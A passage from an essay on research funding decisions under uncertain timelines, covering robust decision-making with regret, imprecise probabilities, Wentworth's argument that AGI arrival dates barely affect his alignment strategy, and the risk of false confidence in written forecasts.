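Two other approaches are meant for cases where the forecaster doesn't know the right probabilities. In robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed for long-term policy problems, planners test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does acceptably in most of them. They often compare options by regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best option in the same future.

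Suppose the funder in the earlier example knows only that the long shot will take between one and ten years. Her regret is at most about 1.0 if she starts with the safe agenda, but it can reach 2.9 if she starts with the long shot. Starting with the safe agenda therefore keeps her largest possible regret as small as it can be, and she can work this out without assigning a probability to any date.

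However, the answer depends on the range of times she considers possible. If she thinks the long shot will take between one and five years, the largest regret from starting with it is about 0.9, and she should now start with it. So even without giving probabilities, she has to judge how long the payoff might take, in this case whether ten years is a serious possibility.

People who use imprecise probabilities replace each probability with a range and act when every value in the range gives the same answer. A funder who puts the long shot's discount factor between 0.5 and 0.7 can start with the long shot, because it ranks first at any value above 0.47. If her range is 0.3 to 0.6, the ranking depends on which value she picks, so she needs another rule, such as assuming the worst. Giving a range is more honest than inventing a single figure, but the ends of the range are estimates too, and someone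 can be just as overconfident about them.

### When dates don't change the choice

An estimate is useful only if it could change what someone does. In *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that when AGI will arrive mostly doesn't affect his strategy. He would change course only if AGI were about 18 to 24 months away, because he thinks it would take that long to put together a makeshift alignment method from whatever people understand by then. Until then, he expects even partial progress on the theory to be worth far more than anything else he could do.

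He compares this with building the tallest possible tower. Someone who keeps improving stone castles will never get a skyscraper, so it's better to study materials and structures. If a deadline suddenly appears, they should start building with the best available knowledge.

If one option is best for every plausible date, Wentworth is right that there is no need to choose between dates. But his claim rests on several estimates. He has to judge that AGI is more than two years away and that a makeshift method would take less than two (he expects under 12 months but allows for delays). He also has to be right that half-finished theory is useful. Before his attempt to build an image editor failed, he expected his work on abstraction to lead to powerful interpretability tools fairly soon.

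If a funder thinks agent foundations will be useless until it is nearly complete, her choice depends on both when the research will be finished and when the deadline will arrive. If the research needs 20 years, a deadline in 10 makes it worthless, but a deadline in 30 might make it the best thing to fund. A funder who agrees with Wentworth about partial progress can largely ignore both dates.

### False confidence

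Once someone writes down a number, other people may trust it too much. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time*, a blog post about Steinhardt's method, reports a researcher's objection that such probabilities might come from thin air. The post replies that people make these judgements anyway, and might as well make them carefully. (Its author disowned the post in 2023, for reasons unrelated to this argument.)

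The reply is correct but incomplete. A funder who calls an agenda "promising" may be as wrong as one who gives it a 30% chance, but her claim is too vague for anyone to check. Written numbers also let other people find mistakes. For example, the 41% forecast for P versus NP seems to count years that had already passed, and we can see this only because the method was published.

But this doesn't remove the danger. If the funder's board reads that the long shot will take 3.5 years, it may forget that her choice between the two agendas was close, or that she made up the size of the prize. It may also trust her number over a colleague's well-founded doubt that has no number attached.

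It would help to report the threshold along with the estimate. She could tell the board that the safe agenda should go first unless the long shot will take less than about four years, or less than two if the prize is half as large. She could add that her own guess is between two and ten years. A board member who knows the research better could then disagree about the time or the prize without redoing the rest of the calculation.
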